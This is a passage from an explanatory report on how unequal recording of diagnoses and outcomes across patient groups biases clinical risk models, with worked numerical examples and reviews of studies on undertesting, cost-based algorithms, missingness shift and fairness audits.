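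Men and women had almost the same recorded rate, but the estimated true rate was 5 percentage points higher for women. A model trained on Duke's records would therefore tend to underestimate women's risk. Black patients had higher observability than White patients.

The estimates for individual groups are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. The Hispanic figure comes from 93 hospital stays, only about 14 of which had a recorded readmission. The figure for Black patients may contain a typing error, since dividing the two rates in its row gives 0.96. The difference between men and women depends heavily on the weights. In the unweighted claims, men had a higher readmission rate than women (31.3% against 29.7%), and using those rates would reverse the result, giving an observability of 0.79 for men and 0.86 for women.

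The weights may also be unreliable. The two datasets seem to use billing codes differently, although Yan argues that these codes make the covariates comparable. Every patient had kidney failure, yet a code for disease of the urinary system, which ought to include kidney failure, appeared for 90.7% of the Duke stays and 56.0% of the claims. Codes in one category of high blood pressure appeared for 39.2% of the Duke stays and 0.8% of the claims. These gaps look more like differences in coding or data processing than in health. The datasets also cover different periods, with the Duke data running from 2015 to 2022 and the claims from 2014 to 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The overall figure of about 92% is plausible, but the group differences need to be confirmed with better-matched data.

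The study also estimated an observability of 0.96 for local patients and 0.87 for distant ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. These estimates don't test the earlier readmission model's assumption that distance doesn't affect readmission, because they rely on the same assumption. The claims data had no variable for living near Duke, so the researchers used the same true readmission rate of 27.4% for both groups.

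Developers can divide a group's predicted risks by its estimated observability. In the example at the start of this section, dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the correct average of 20%. The correction can still be wrong for individuals, because observability probably varies within the group too.

Developers without suitable external data can work out how low observability would have to be to change a decision. With a 15% risk threshold for phone calls, patients whose predicted risk is 12% should get one if observability is below 0.8. A telephone survey of a random sample of discharged patients might show whether it is, if most of them answer.

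### Untested patients counted as healthy

Insurance claims don't show a disease that nobody has tested for. Many definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture, for example, so patients who never get one count as not having sepsis. If the tests are accurate, observability is then the share of patients with the disease who get tested.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of difference in testing. Disparate censorship means doctors test one group less often overall, which may be appropriate if its members are healthier. Undertesting means doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. The paper uses theory and simulations to examine when a model trained on the resulting outcomes would rank patients less accurately in one group than in another.

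- **If P(X) and P(Y | X) are equal in both groups,** no gap in ranking appears, even with undertesting, because the model cannot tell the groups apart.
- **If only P(X) differs,** a gap can appear when doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect on the gap.
- **If P(Y | X) differs,** a gap can appear unless doctors' decisions to test follow the same pattern as true risk within each group.

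Covariate shift is the case in which only P(X) differs, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens mention differences in healthcare use and consent as possible causes. A covariate shift that would do little harm if outcomes were recorded correctly can become harmful when doctors also test the groups unequally.

A model can be unsafe even when there is no gap in ranking. In one simulation, the dataset missed nearly all cases in the lower-risk group, yet the difference in AUC was at most 0.01. A model can put patients in the right order while greatly underestimating the risk for all of them, which matters if doctors act on a fixed threshold. The simulation was also unrealistically easy, because the covariates determined exactly who had the disease.

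The same researchers found that Black patients at a Boston hospital were less likely than White patients to have several common tests during an admission, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. They note that this doesn't prove undertesting, because the comparison didn't account for how ill the patients were. Chang and colleagues later studied matched emergency visits in Boston and found that Black patients were about 8% less likely than White patients to have a blood culture. If both groups had the same rate of infection and each test were equally likely to find one, Black patients' recorded infection rate would also be about 8% lower. The real gap may be smaller, because doctors probably test the most obvious cases in both groups, or larger if doctors miss serious cases in one group. The study couldn't measure the effect on a model, because nobody knows which untested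 patients were infected.

One alternative is to train only on tested patients. This works if the recorded covariates account for everything that affects both testing and disease, and if doctors test enough patients of every kind. But it discards a lot of data, and the model may be wrong about the kinds of patients doctors rarely test.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method that uses both tested and untested patients. It first trains a disease model on tested patients and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested. The disease model then gives each untested patient a probability of disease in place of the 0, and the method retrains it on these probabilities and the real test results. During retraining, a penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, most strongly for those whom doctors would usually test.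 This offsets the extra recorded cases in groups that doctors test more. The method keeps updating the probabilities and retraining the disease model until the estimates settle.

In the main simulation, where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were treated as healthy. Training only on tested patients gave a higher median AUC, 0.815, but the new method's accuracy differed less between groups and was higher in the worst cases.

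Chang and Wiens also tried the method on 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some of them to imitate biased testing. The method's median AUC was 0.620, higher than any other correction they tried and close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. However, three of the other eight methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients.

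The method assumes that, among patients with the same covariates, group membership doesn't affect the chance of disease. It also gives no information about patients who have no chance of being tested, such as people who never reach a doctor.

### Healthcare cost as a measure of need

A fully recorded outcome can also mean different things in different groups. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's care costs for the following year. People who can't easily get care tend to cost less than equally ill people who can.

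The study compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The health system referred patients above the 55th percentile of predicted risk to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference.

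The algorithm excluded race and was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked only cost, the outcome the algorithm predicted, would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of health.

The researchers estimated that removing the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, using illnesses the patients turned out to have. A real algorithm has to predict those illnesses, so it would probably achieve less. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk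 group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The patients selected by the chronic conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a buyer who mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost.

Enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, but their decisions removed little of the bias. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

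The number of chronic conditions is a better outcome than cost, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on diagnosis codes and people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed disease. If Black patients' records were less complete, the study would have underestimated the difference in health. Developers who replace cost with diagnoses therefore still need to check whether diagnoses are recorded equally across groups.

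KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) named Optum as the algorithm's maker. After the study, the researchers offered free help to remove bias from other healthcare algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The case is still a standard example of bias, used for example in KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in KFF's podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). It's unclear how many health systems still choose patients by predicted cost.

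Hospitals that buy models may have to check for themselves whether outcomes are recorded equally. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while US federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist urges health systems to demand transparency from vendors and provides a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. A buyer should ask exactly which recorded variable a model predicts, since a "risk score" may forecast cost, and "readmission" may mean only readmission to the same hospital.

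## Telling covariate shift from a change in what the record means

Unequal recording can produce concept shift where there would otherwise be covariate shift or no shift. If doctors record one group's diseases less often, patients with no recorded diagnosis are at higher risk in that group than in the other, even when true health is related to the outcome in the same way in both.

### One disease recorded at two rates

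Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 40% of the people in each have hypertension. In both groups, the outcome happens to 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of people without it, and the dataset captures every outcome. Doctors have recorded hypertension for 80% of the people who have it in group A, but for only 40% in group B. There are no false records. These are the numbers for 1,000 people in each group:

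| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, recorded | 320 | 160 |
| Hypertension, not recorded | 80 | 240 |
| No hypertension | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone without a record of hypertension | 680 | 840 |
| Outcomes among them | 46 | 78 |
| Outcome rate among them | 6.8% | 9.3% |

People with a record of hypertension have a 20% risk in both groups. A model trained on both groups, with this record as its only input, predicts a risk of 124 / 1,520, or 8.2%, for everyone else. That is 1.4 percentage points too high for group A and 1.1 too low for group B. The true covariates don't differ between the groups, so all of the error comes from recording.

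Let π be the share of a group with the disease, s the share of cases on record, and r₁ and r₀ the risks with and without the disease. Then

outcome rate without a record = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) × π(1 − s) / (1 − πs).

The fraction is the share of people without a record who have the disease, which is 12% in group A and 29% in group B. It depends on the prevalence π as well as the recording rate s, so a gap can appear even when doctors record the disease equally well in both groups. If they record 80% of cases in each, but 40% of one group and 60% of the other have hypertension, the outcome rates among people without a record are 6.8% and 8.5%. This is ordinary covariate shift in the true covariates but concept shift in the recorded ones.

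The rate can also change over time without any change in health. If doctors began recording hypertension as well in group B as they do in group A, the rate among group B members without a record would fall from 9.3% to 6.8%. Butler and colleagues describe a similar effect in oncology, the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive tests change the disease stage patients are assigned and make the data appear to shift.

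The example assumes that unrecorded hypertension is as dangerous as recorded hypertension. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), which compares diagnosis codes with measured results, notes that a code may be missing because a doctor judged that a borderline value didn't need one. Unrecorded cases would then be milder than recorded ones, and the gap between the groups smaller. The gap could also be larger, because undiagnosed disease goes untreated. The same work found that doctors recognised kidney disease and anaemia more often in people who had had tests in the previous year, so recording may partly depend on contact with care.

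### Why weighting on the record cannot remove the difference

Suppose a developer has outcomes only for group A and weights its data to resemble group B, where recorded hypertension is half as common. The developer gives each person in group A a weight of 0.5 if they have a hypertension record and 1.24 if they don't, so the weighted data have the same share of recorded hypertension as group B. But the 680 people in group A without a record all have the same weight, so the outcome rate among them is still 6.8%, while the rate among people in group B without a record is 9.3%.

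Giving group B more weight in the combined data doesn't solve the problem either. Counting each of its members three times raises the shared estimate from 8.2% to 8.75%, which is more accurate for group B but less accurate for group A. The two groups need different estimates, so the model needs an input that distinguishes them.

One candidate is a flag for whether staff checked the patient. Suppose staff measured blood pressure in 80% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of who had hypertension, and the dataset shows whom they measured. In both groups, the outcome rate is then 20% for people with recorded hypertension, 5% for people with a normal reading and 11% for people without a reading. The groups differ only in how many people have no reading (20% and 60%). This is pure covariate shift, so one model can be right for both groups.

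Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove a general version of this in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They consider two datasets whose true covariates and outcomes have the same distribution, but in which zeros replace some values at different rates. If these zeros are flagged, the difference between the datasets is covariate shift, provided that the gaps are random or depend only on covariates that are never missing. Without the flags, the covariate shift assumption fails. The condition on the gaps matters when access is unequal, because if staff mainly measured people who looked ill, the risk among unmeasured people could differ between the groups, and the flags wouldn't be enough.

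Medical records are often missing flags. Zhou and colleagues worked with a US healthcare provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for the disease. According to federal data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or mass vaccination site that didn't report to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly, and a model trained on the old records would be using an input whose meaning had changed.

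Zhou and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no flags. Recorded hypertension is half as common in group B as in group A, so a developer can delete half of group A's hypertension entries at random and train on the result. The outcome rate among people without an entry then rises to 9.3%, the correct rate for group B. But this works only because true prevalence is the same in both groups. If 20% of group B had hypertension and doctors recorded 80% of cases, the recorded rate would still be 16%, but the correct estimate for people without an entry would be 5.7%.

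A version of the correction for linear models worked very well in simulations that met the assumptions. In one, average error fell from 1.26 to 0.19, on a scale where always guessing the average outcome scores 1. But the correction made predictions worse on real intensive-care records from two hospitals, where the task was to predict death within 48 hours. When a model was moved from one hospital to the other, AUC fell from 0.593 without correction to 0.540 or 0.555, depending on which of two versions of the correction was used. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.576 to 0.556 or 0.511. Zhou and colleagues think that the hospitals' patients probably differed in other ways, and that staff may have chosen tests according to how ill patients were.

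### Drawing the cause of a shift

In a causal diagram of the hypertension example, arrows run from hypertension to both the outcome and the record, from healthcare access to the record, and from group membership to access. The record is a collider because both hypertension and access affect it. Hypertension and group membership are unrelated in the whole population, but among people without a record, members of group B are more likely to have the disease. Group membership therefore helps predict the outcome for people with identical records.

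In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal diagrams to describe differences between subgroups. Their four simplest cases differ partly in whether the covariates cause the outcome, as hypertension causes strokes, or the outcome causes the covariates, as a heart attack causes chest pain.

| Shift | Direction of cause | Equal in both groups | Different | Example |
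|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X causes Y | P(Y given X) | P(X) | One group is older, with the same risk at each age |
| Outcome shift | X causes Y | P(X) | P(Y given X) | An unrecorded factor raises one group's risk |
| Label shift | Y causes X | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
| Presentation shift | Y causes X | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

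Covariate shift is the only case in which group membership adds nothing to a prediction once the covariates are known. In the other three cases, a model without the group variable can't be the best possible model for every group.

A diagram can also help a developer choose inputs before seeing any data from a new site. In *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) give an invented example in which a model predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinicians measure temperature at one site, and patients report their own at another. The diagram has an arrow from site to temperature, so the researchers drop temperature and keep the two inputs whose joint relation to flu is the same at every site. In simulations, a model with all three inputs became less accurate as the sites became more different, while the smaller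 model's accuracy stayed level. However, the smaller model's error rates differed more between age groups until the researchers added a fairness constraint.

Dropping information about recording isn't always the safer choice. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours, training models on weekday admissions and testing them on weekend ones. Although staff order tests differently at weekends, the model that learned which of 21 tests staff ordered and when did better on weekend admissions than models that ignored this information.

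### Two explanations for the same data

The diagram for the hypertension example includes true hypertension, which the dataset does not. An analyst who has only the records could explain group B's data in at least two ways:

| Group B | Worse recording | Higher risk without hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 40% | 20% |
| Share of cases on record | 40% | 80% |
| Outcome rate with hypertension | 20% | 20% |
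| Outcome rate without hypertension | 5% | 8.75% |
| **In the dataset:** people with recorded hypertension | 16% | 16% |
| **In the dataset:** outcome rate with a record | 20% | 20% |
| **In the dataset:** outcome rate without a record | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| **Outside the dataset:** people without a record who have hypertension | 29% | 5% |

A larger sample would not distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same records. A screening programme would find a lot of treatable disease in group B if the first explanation is right, but little if the second is, in which case researchers should look for another cause of the extra risk.

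Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that this problem is general. Hospital records can't show that a disease has the same effect on outcomes at every hospital if outcome rates differ between hospitals among patients whose records look alike. Even when the effect is the same, there is always a model in which it varies between hospitals that would produce the same data. For a disease that is either present or absent, outcome rates differ in this way whenever the disease affects the outcome, its prevalence varies between hospitals, and the records don't fully show who has it. In one worked example, the rates differ by 9.6 percentage points between two hospitals where the disease has the same effect. Equal outcome rates wouldn't prove that the effects are equal either.

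New measurements can settle the question. According to Shahin and colleagues, one test is enough if it fully captures the aspects of health that affect the outcome and every hospital gives it to every patient. For a disease that is present or absent, two imperfect tests are also enough if their errors are independent and prevalence differs between hospitals. In the hypertension example, a hospital could measure blood pressure in a random sample of people in group B who have no record of hypertension. It should find the disease in about 29% of them under the first explanation and 5% under the second, so 100 people would probably be enough if most of those invited came.

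### Patients with many and few visits

In *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018) tested how well models transfer between high and low users of care. They studied emergency patients who had a troponin test for heart damage. The models predicted whether the result would be 0.04 ng/mL or higher within seven days. High users had made more than eight visits to the same hospital network in the previous year, and the rest were low users.

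The researchers trained models on 7,000 patients from each group, using one of two kinds of input. The first was a list of 2,372 diagnoses and medications, each marked 1 if it appeared in the patient's record from the past year and 0 if it didn't. The second was the raw electrocardiogram (EKG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, from the start of the emergency visit. They tested every model on other patients from both groups, 2,298 low-use and 4,491 high-use.

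With diagnoses and medications as inputs, a model trained on high-use patients ranked risk significantly better for high-use patients than a model trained on low-use patients did, but slightly worse for low-use patients. With EKGs as inputs, the training group made little difference.

Two further measures were meant to explain why:

- **Covariate stability** compares the predictions for high-use and low-use patients who had the same test result. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
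- **Predictive stability** compares how often high-use and low-use patients with the same predicted risk had a positive result.

EKG models were far more stable on the first measure, but the two kinds of model were similar on the second, with average differences of about 5 to 8 percentage points. Miller and colleagues call these differences small and conclude that the main problem with diagnoses and medications is covariate instability, caused by differences in how patients seek care. However, only 12% of low-use and 21% of high-use test patients had a positive result, so a difference of 5 to 8 points could easily affect treatment.

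The covariate measure also conditions on the outcome, so it compares P(X | Y) between groups instead of P(X), the distribution that changes in covariate shift as usually defined. In the hypertension example, 58% of the people in group A who had the outcome also had a record of hypertension, compared with 29% in group B. The covariate measure would be 0.29, while the predictive measure would never exceed 2.5 percentage points. An analyst might conclude that the covariates were unstable and their relation to the outcome nearly stable, although the groups differ only in what a missing record means. A true covariate shift could give a similar result.

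The study has other limits as evidence about access. It includes only patients a doctor chose to test, so it leaves out people who stayed at home or whose heart attack went unsuspected. The low-use group mixes healthy people with people who couldn't get care and people who got it from another network. The rate of positive results was 17.7% among high-use training patients and 21.0% among high-use test patients, a bigger difference than a random split would normally produce. The finding that EKGs transfer better is plausible and is a reason to consider physiological signals as inputs, but it comes from one task in one hospital network.

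### Splitting a performance gap into parts

When a model performs worse in one group than in another, an auditor can estimate how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients and how much from the relation between covariates and outcome. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing one of them at a time. Let R_A(x) be the model's average error for patients in group A with covariates x, and R_B(x) the same for group B. Let E_A, E_B and E_S be averages over group A's patients, group B's patients and a shared mix of patients common in both. Then

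gap = (E_S[R_A] − E_A[R_A]) + E_S[R_B − R_A] + (E_B[R_B] − E_S[R_B]).

The first and last parts come from the covariates, and the middle part from P(Y | X). To build the shared mix, the auditor trains a second model to predict each patient's group. If the samples are the same size, each patient in group A gets a weight equal to the estimated probability of being in group B, and vice versa. Patients who could easily be in either group count the most.

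Suppose a developer trains a model on group A in the hypertension example and uses it in group B. The error here is 100 times the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0).

| Mix of patients | Relation to the outcome | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 9.41 | |
| Shared | Group A | 8.45 | −0.96 |
| Shared | Group B | 10.15 | +1.70 |
| Group B | Group B | 9.69 | −0.46 |

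The total gap is only 0.28, which an auditor could easily dismiss. The change in what a missing record means adds 1.70 to the gap, but Group B also has fewer patients with recorded hypertension, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict, and this offsets most of the increase.

Retraining won't necessarily remove a large middle part. Among people without a record, the error rises from 6.31 in group A to 8.49 in group B. A model that gave group B the correct 9.3% would still have an error of 8.42, because the record doesn't show which of those people have hypertension. Recalibration would correct the average risk, but separating the people at 20% risk from those at 5% would require better information.

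Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each part. If the first is large, the new population has more of the patients for whom the model already predicted poorly, and weighting the existing data may be enough. If the middle part is large, developers need new outcome data or new covariates. If the last is large, the new population includes kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and developers need data on them. In a test with census data, a model of employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and the method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to P(Y | X). Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

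They also used satellite images to test a method that forces a model's internal features to look alike in the training and target data. The method reduced the loss from the shift in covariates but increased the loss from the change in how covariates relate to the outcome, and the model did no better overall. Making the medical records of two groups look alike could fail in the same way.

The comparison needs overlap, which means that both groups must contain similar patients. If every patient in group A has had a heart ultrasound and nobody in group B has, the data can't show whether an ultrasound result means the same in both. Adding covariates makes a lack of overlap more likely, because each combination of values becomes rarer. If a covariate defines the groups, there is no overlap at all. This would happen if an auditor split patients at eight visits, as Miller and colleagues did, and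 then included the number of visits as a covariate.

The result also depends on the reference mix. In the hypertension example, the part due to P(Y | X) is 1.70 with the shared mix, 1.48 with group A's mix and 1.83 with group B's. Economists have the same problem when they split group differences in pay or health. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) notes that the split is sensitive to the reference chosen, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that a different reference group can reverse the conclusion. An auditor should therefore report the split for more than one reference.

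Newer methods try to identify which variables account for a drop in performance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, studied a model that predicted readmission within 30 days at a large safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The model's accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in covariates, and two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health contributed the most. The hospital's clinicians found this credible because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The method can't distinguish a diagnosis that is truly more common from one that is only recorded more often. Feng and colleagues suggest that retraining the model may be appropriate if the patients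 differ, but that staff may need to change how they keep records if the documentation differs.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), presents a method for finding subgroups in which a model performs much worse in a new place. They applied it to a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the covariate part of the drop and the P(Y | X) part. When one variable explains both, its definition may have changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this one differently. After they corrected the extraction, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. This kind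 of error is easy to fix, so it makes sense to check for it before collecting new data or retraining.

### When several things shift at once

The mix of patients, the way data are recorded and the outcome can all differ between two places. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, call this a compound shift. They draw a causal diagram and test whether the place directly affects each variable. For each test, they weight the data so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in both places, then check whether the variable itself still differs.

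Their first case was a model that identified skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point in US data and almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The tests showed direct effects on everything examined. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed even among comparable patients with the same condition. For example, older women with one common growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US.

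In the second case, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on patients in the hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for other patients in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac ones. Using the tests, the researchers found direct effects of the type of unit on age, sex, past diagnoses and treatments. All of these were probably influenced by the reason for admission, which wasn't an input to the model.

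The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups. This cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but the gap grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A fairness correction that works on a hospital's own test data may therefore widen the gap among patients who differ from those in the test data in several ways, including people whose records are less complete.

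The tests can miss a shift in a small sample, so Schrouff and colleagues use them to find possible problems, not to prove that a variable is stable. Unequal recording is also hard to detect with these tests, because the diagram includes only what the dataset contains. A difference in past diagnoses between two units could reflect a difference in disease or in documentation.

### Choosing a correction

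Once an auditor has confirmed that outcomes are recorded equally well across groups, they can start by comparing the groups' outcome rates among patients with the same recorded values. More than one mechanism can produce each pattern in this table, so the auditor should take a new measurement or examine how staff made the records before attempting an expensive correction.

| Observed pattern | Likely mechanism | Correction that could work |
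|---|---|---|
| Recorded covariates differ, but outcome rates are equal at the same recorded values | Covariate shift | Often none if the model is flexible; otherwise weighting, or more data on the rarer patients |
| Outcome rates are equal with a recorded disease, but higher in one group without a record | Missed diagnoses, or a higher risk from another cause | Measure a sample of people without a record; if diagnoses are missing, measure everyone or add a flag for who was tested |
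| Outcome rates are lower in one group among people with a recorded disease | False or milder diagnoses in that group | Require a second code or a measured value |
| Outcome rates are higher in one group at every recorded value | An unrecorded risk factor, or worse care | Add the missing covariate, or recalibrate with outcomes from that group |
| The same variable explains both the covariate part and the P(Y given X) part of a gap | The variable has a different definition or extraction in each place | Correct the definition and repeat the analysis |
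| A second model can nearly always tell which group a patient is in | Too little overlap to compare the groups | Collect data on the missing kinds of patient, or compare the groups on fewer covariates |
| Covariates, recording and outcomes all differ | Compound shift | Collect data where clinicians will use the model, and test every correction there |

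## Testing the model on patients with less access to care

Developers often test a clinical model by race, sex or insurance because those variables are already in the dataset. These tests can easily miss a problem caused by differences in access. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) used survey answers from participants in All of Us, the US volunteer programme. Among them, 49.8% of White participants, 39.4% of Black participants and 32.5% of Hispanic participants reported no trouble affording care and no delays in getting it over the past year. Suppose a model identifies 66% of future diabetes cases among people with no such trouble and 57% among everyone else, and race makes no other difference. Its sensitivity would be about 61.5% for White participants and 60.5% for Black participants. The nine-point gap by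 access would appear as a one-point gap by race, which most auditors would ignore.

### Grouping patients by access

The most direct way to learn about access is to ask patients. The All of Us survey asked whether people had put off care or struggled to afford it, and about reasons such as transport, childcare and being unable to take time off work. A hospital could add two or three such questions to its intake form. However, poor access needs to be defined carefully. Zink and colleagues counted taking a cheaper prescription to save money as a cost problem, and 54% of participants had a problem with cost or delay. A group that broad includes many people who got nearly all the care they needed, so any effect on the model will probably look smaller than it is for people like Dana.

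Visit counts are easier to use because every EHR has them. But a model can seem to work well for patients with few visits because most of them are healthy. Hospitals with linked claims can also group patients by data continuity. These measures identify different patients, so it's worth testing the model with every available measure.

Access to care may affect a model's performance most in combination with other patient traits. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes a method that searches for subgroups in which a model does unusually well or badly. Most of the subgroups it found combined three or more characteristics, and they changed with the measure of performance. A search through many small groups will find some large gaps by chance, so an auditor who uses such a method should confirm the results on new patients.

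### What to measure

Suppose a model predicts each person's risk of admission to hospital within a year, and nurses phone everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 100 will be admitted.

| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| People with a predicted risk of 30% | 200 | 100 |
| Predicted risk for everyone else | 5% | 7.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 10% |
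| Sensitivity at the 15% threshold | 60% | 30% |
| Specificity at the 15% threshold | 84% | 92% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups. For example, 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% are admitted. But the nurses reach only half as many future admissions in the group with poor access, because fewer of its high-risk members have records that reveal the risk. Lowering the threshold for this group wouldn't help much, since the remaining 900 people all have the same predicted risk and the nurses would have to phone all of them. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss this problem. The AUC alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too low.

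For each group, an audit should therefore report:

- **Sensitivity at the threshold clinicians will use,** with the specificity and the share of patients flagged.
- **Calibration,** overall and within bands of predicted risk. A common summary is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if high predictions are too high and low ones too low.
- **The AUC** within the group.
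- **The number of outcomes, and a 95% confidence interval** for every figure and for every gap between groups.

Even very good calibration may only mean that a model correctly predicts how much care people use. In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, one model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits, close to the observed total of 137,301, but that total includes only the visits that people managed to make. A second model, trained on a different population to gauge the effect of unequal access, predicted 8.9% more visits.

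The number of outcomes often limits what an audit can find. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 outcomes, and estimating the gap between two groups that precisely takes about 740 in each. If 0.6% of people develop the disease, each group needs around 123,000 people. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) shows how to report a result from a small group well. The model's AUC was lowest for Hispanic patients, at 0.82, but the confidence interval was 0.15 wide and included the estimates for every other ethnic group. The paper concludes that there isn't enough data to tell whether the difference is real and recommends further evaluation before deployment.

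Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups whose patients differ, so a real gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is badly built. They recommend adding a weighted comparison, which is similar to the method for splitting a performance gap but simpler. The auditor weights the whole population to resemble the subgroup, then subtracts the model's performance on this weighted population from its performance in the subgroup. A result near zero suggests that the mix of patients explains the gap. However, a model that fits badly for the kinds of patient common in the subgroup would give the same result, so the auditor should report the unweighted figures too.

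### Diabetes prediction in All of Us

Zink and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on access, from 134,513 participants who had answered the survey and had a linked EHR. The standard care group (62,454 people) had no problem with cost or delay, the cost-constrained group (57,654) had trouble affording care, and the delayed care group (46,582) had put care off. Of the delayed care group, 69% were also in the cost-constrained group.

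The researchers first compared the conditions that participants reported with those in their EHRs. For 29 of 37 conditions, the EHR was significantly more likely to lack a self-reported diagnosis if the person had poor access to care. EHRs lacked 47% of self-reported hypertension diagnoses in people with poor access and 41% in people with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

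These differences are consistent but small compared with how much is missing for everyone. *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* reports that, up to the most recent release, All of Us obtained its EHR data directly from healthcare provider organisations, so care from providers outside the programme would usually be absent. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* also cites internal investigations that found significant potential for missing data. In a regression that controlled for the type of condition, poor access lowered the chance of a diagnosis appearing in the EHR by about one percentage point, or two when only the past year's entries were counted. People with poor access had an average of 2.0 diagnoses missing from their EHRs, compared with 1.7 for people with standard care, but they also reported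 more illness and so had more diagnoses that could be missing. The study treats participants' answers as correct, although people can misremember a diagnosis or prefer not to mention it.

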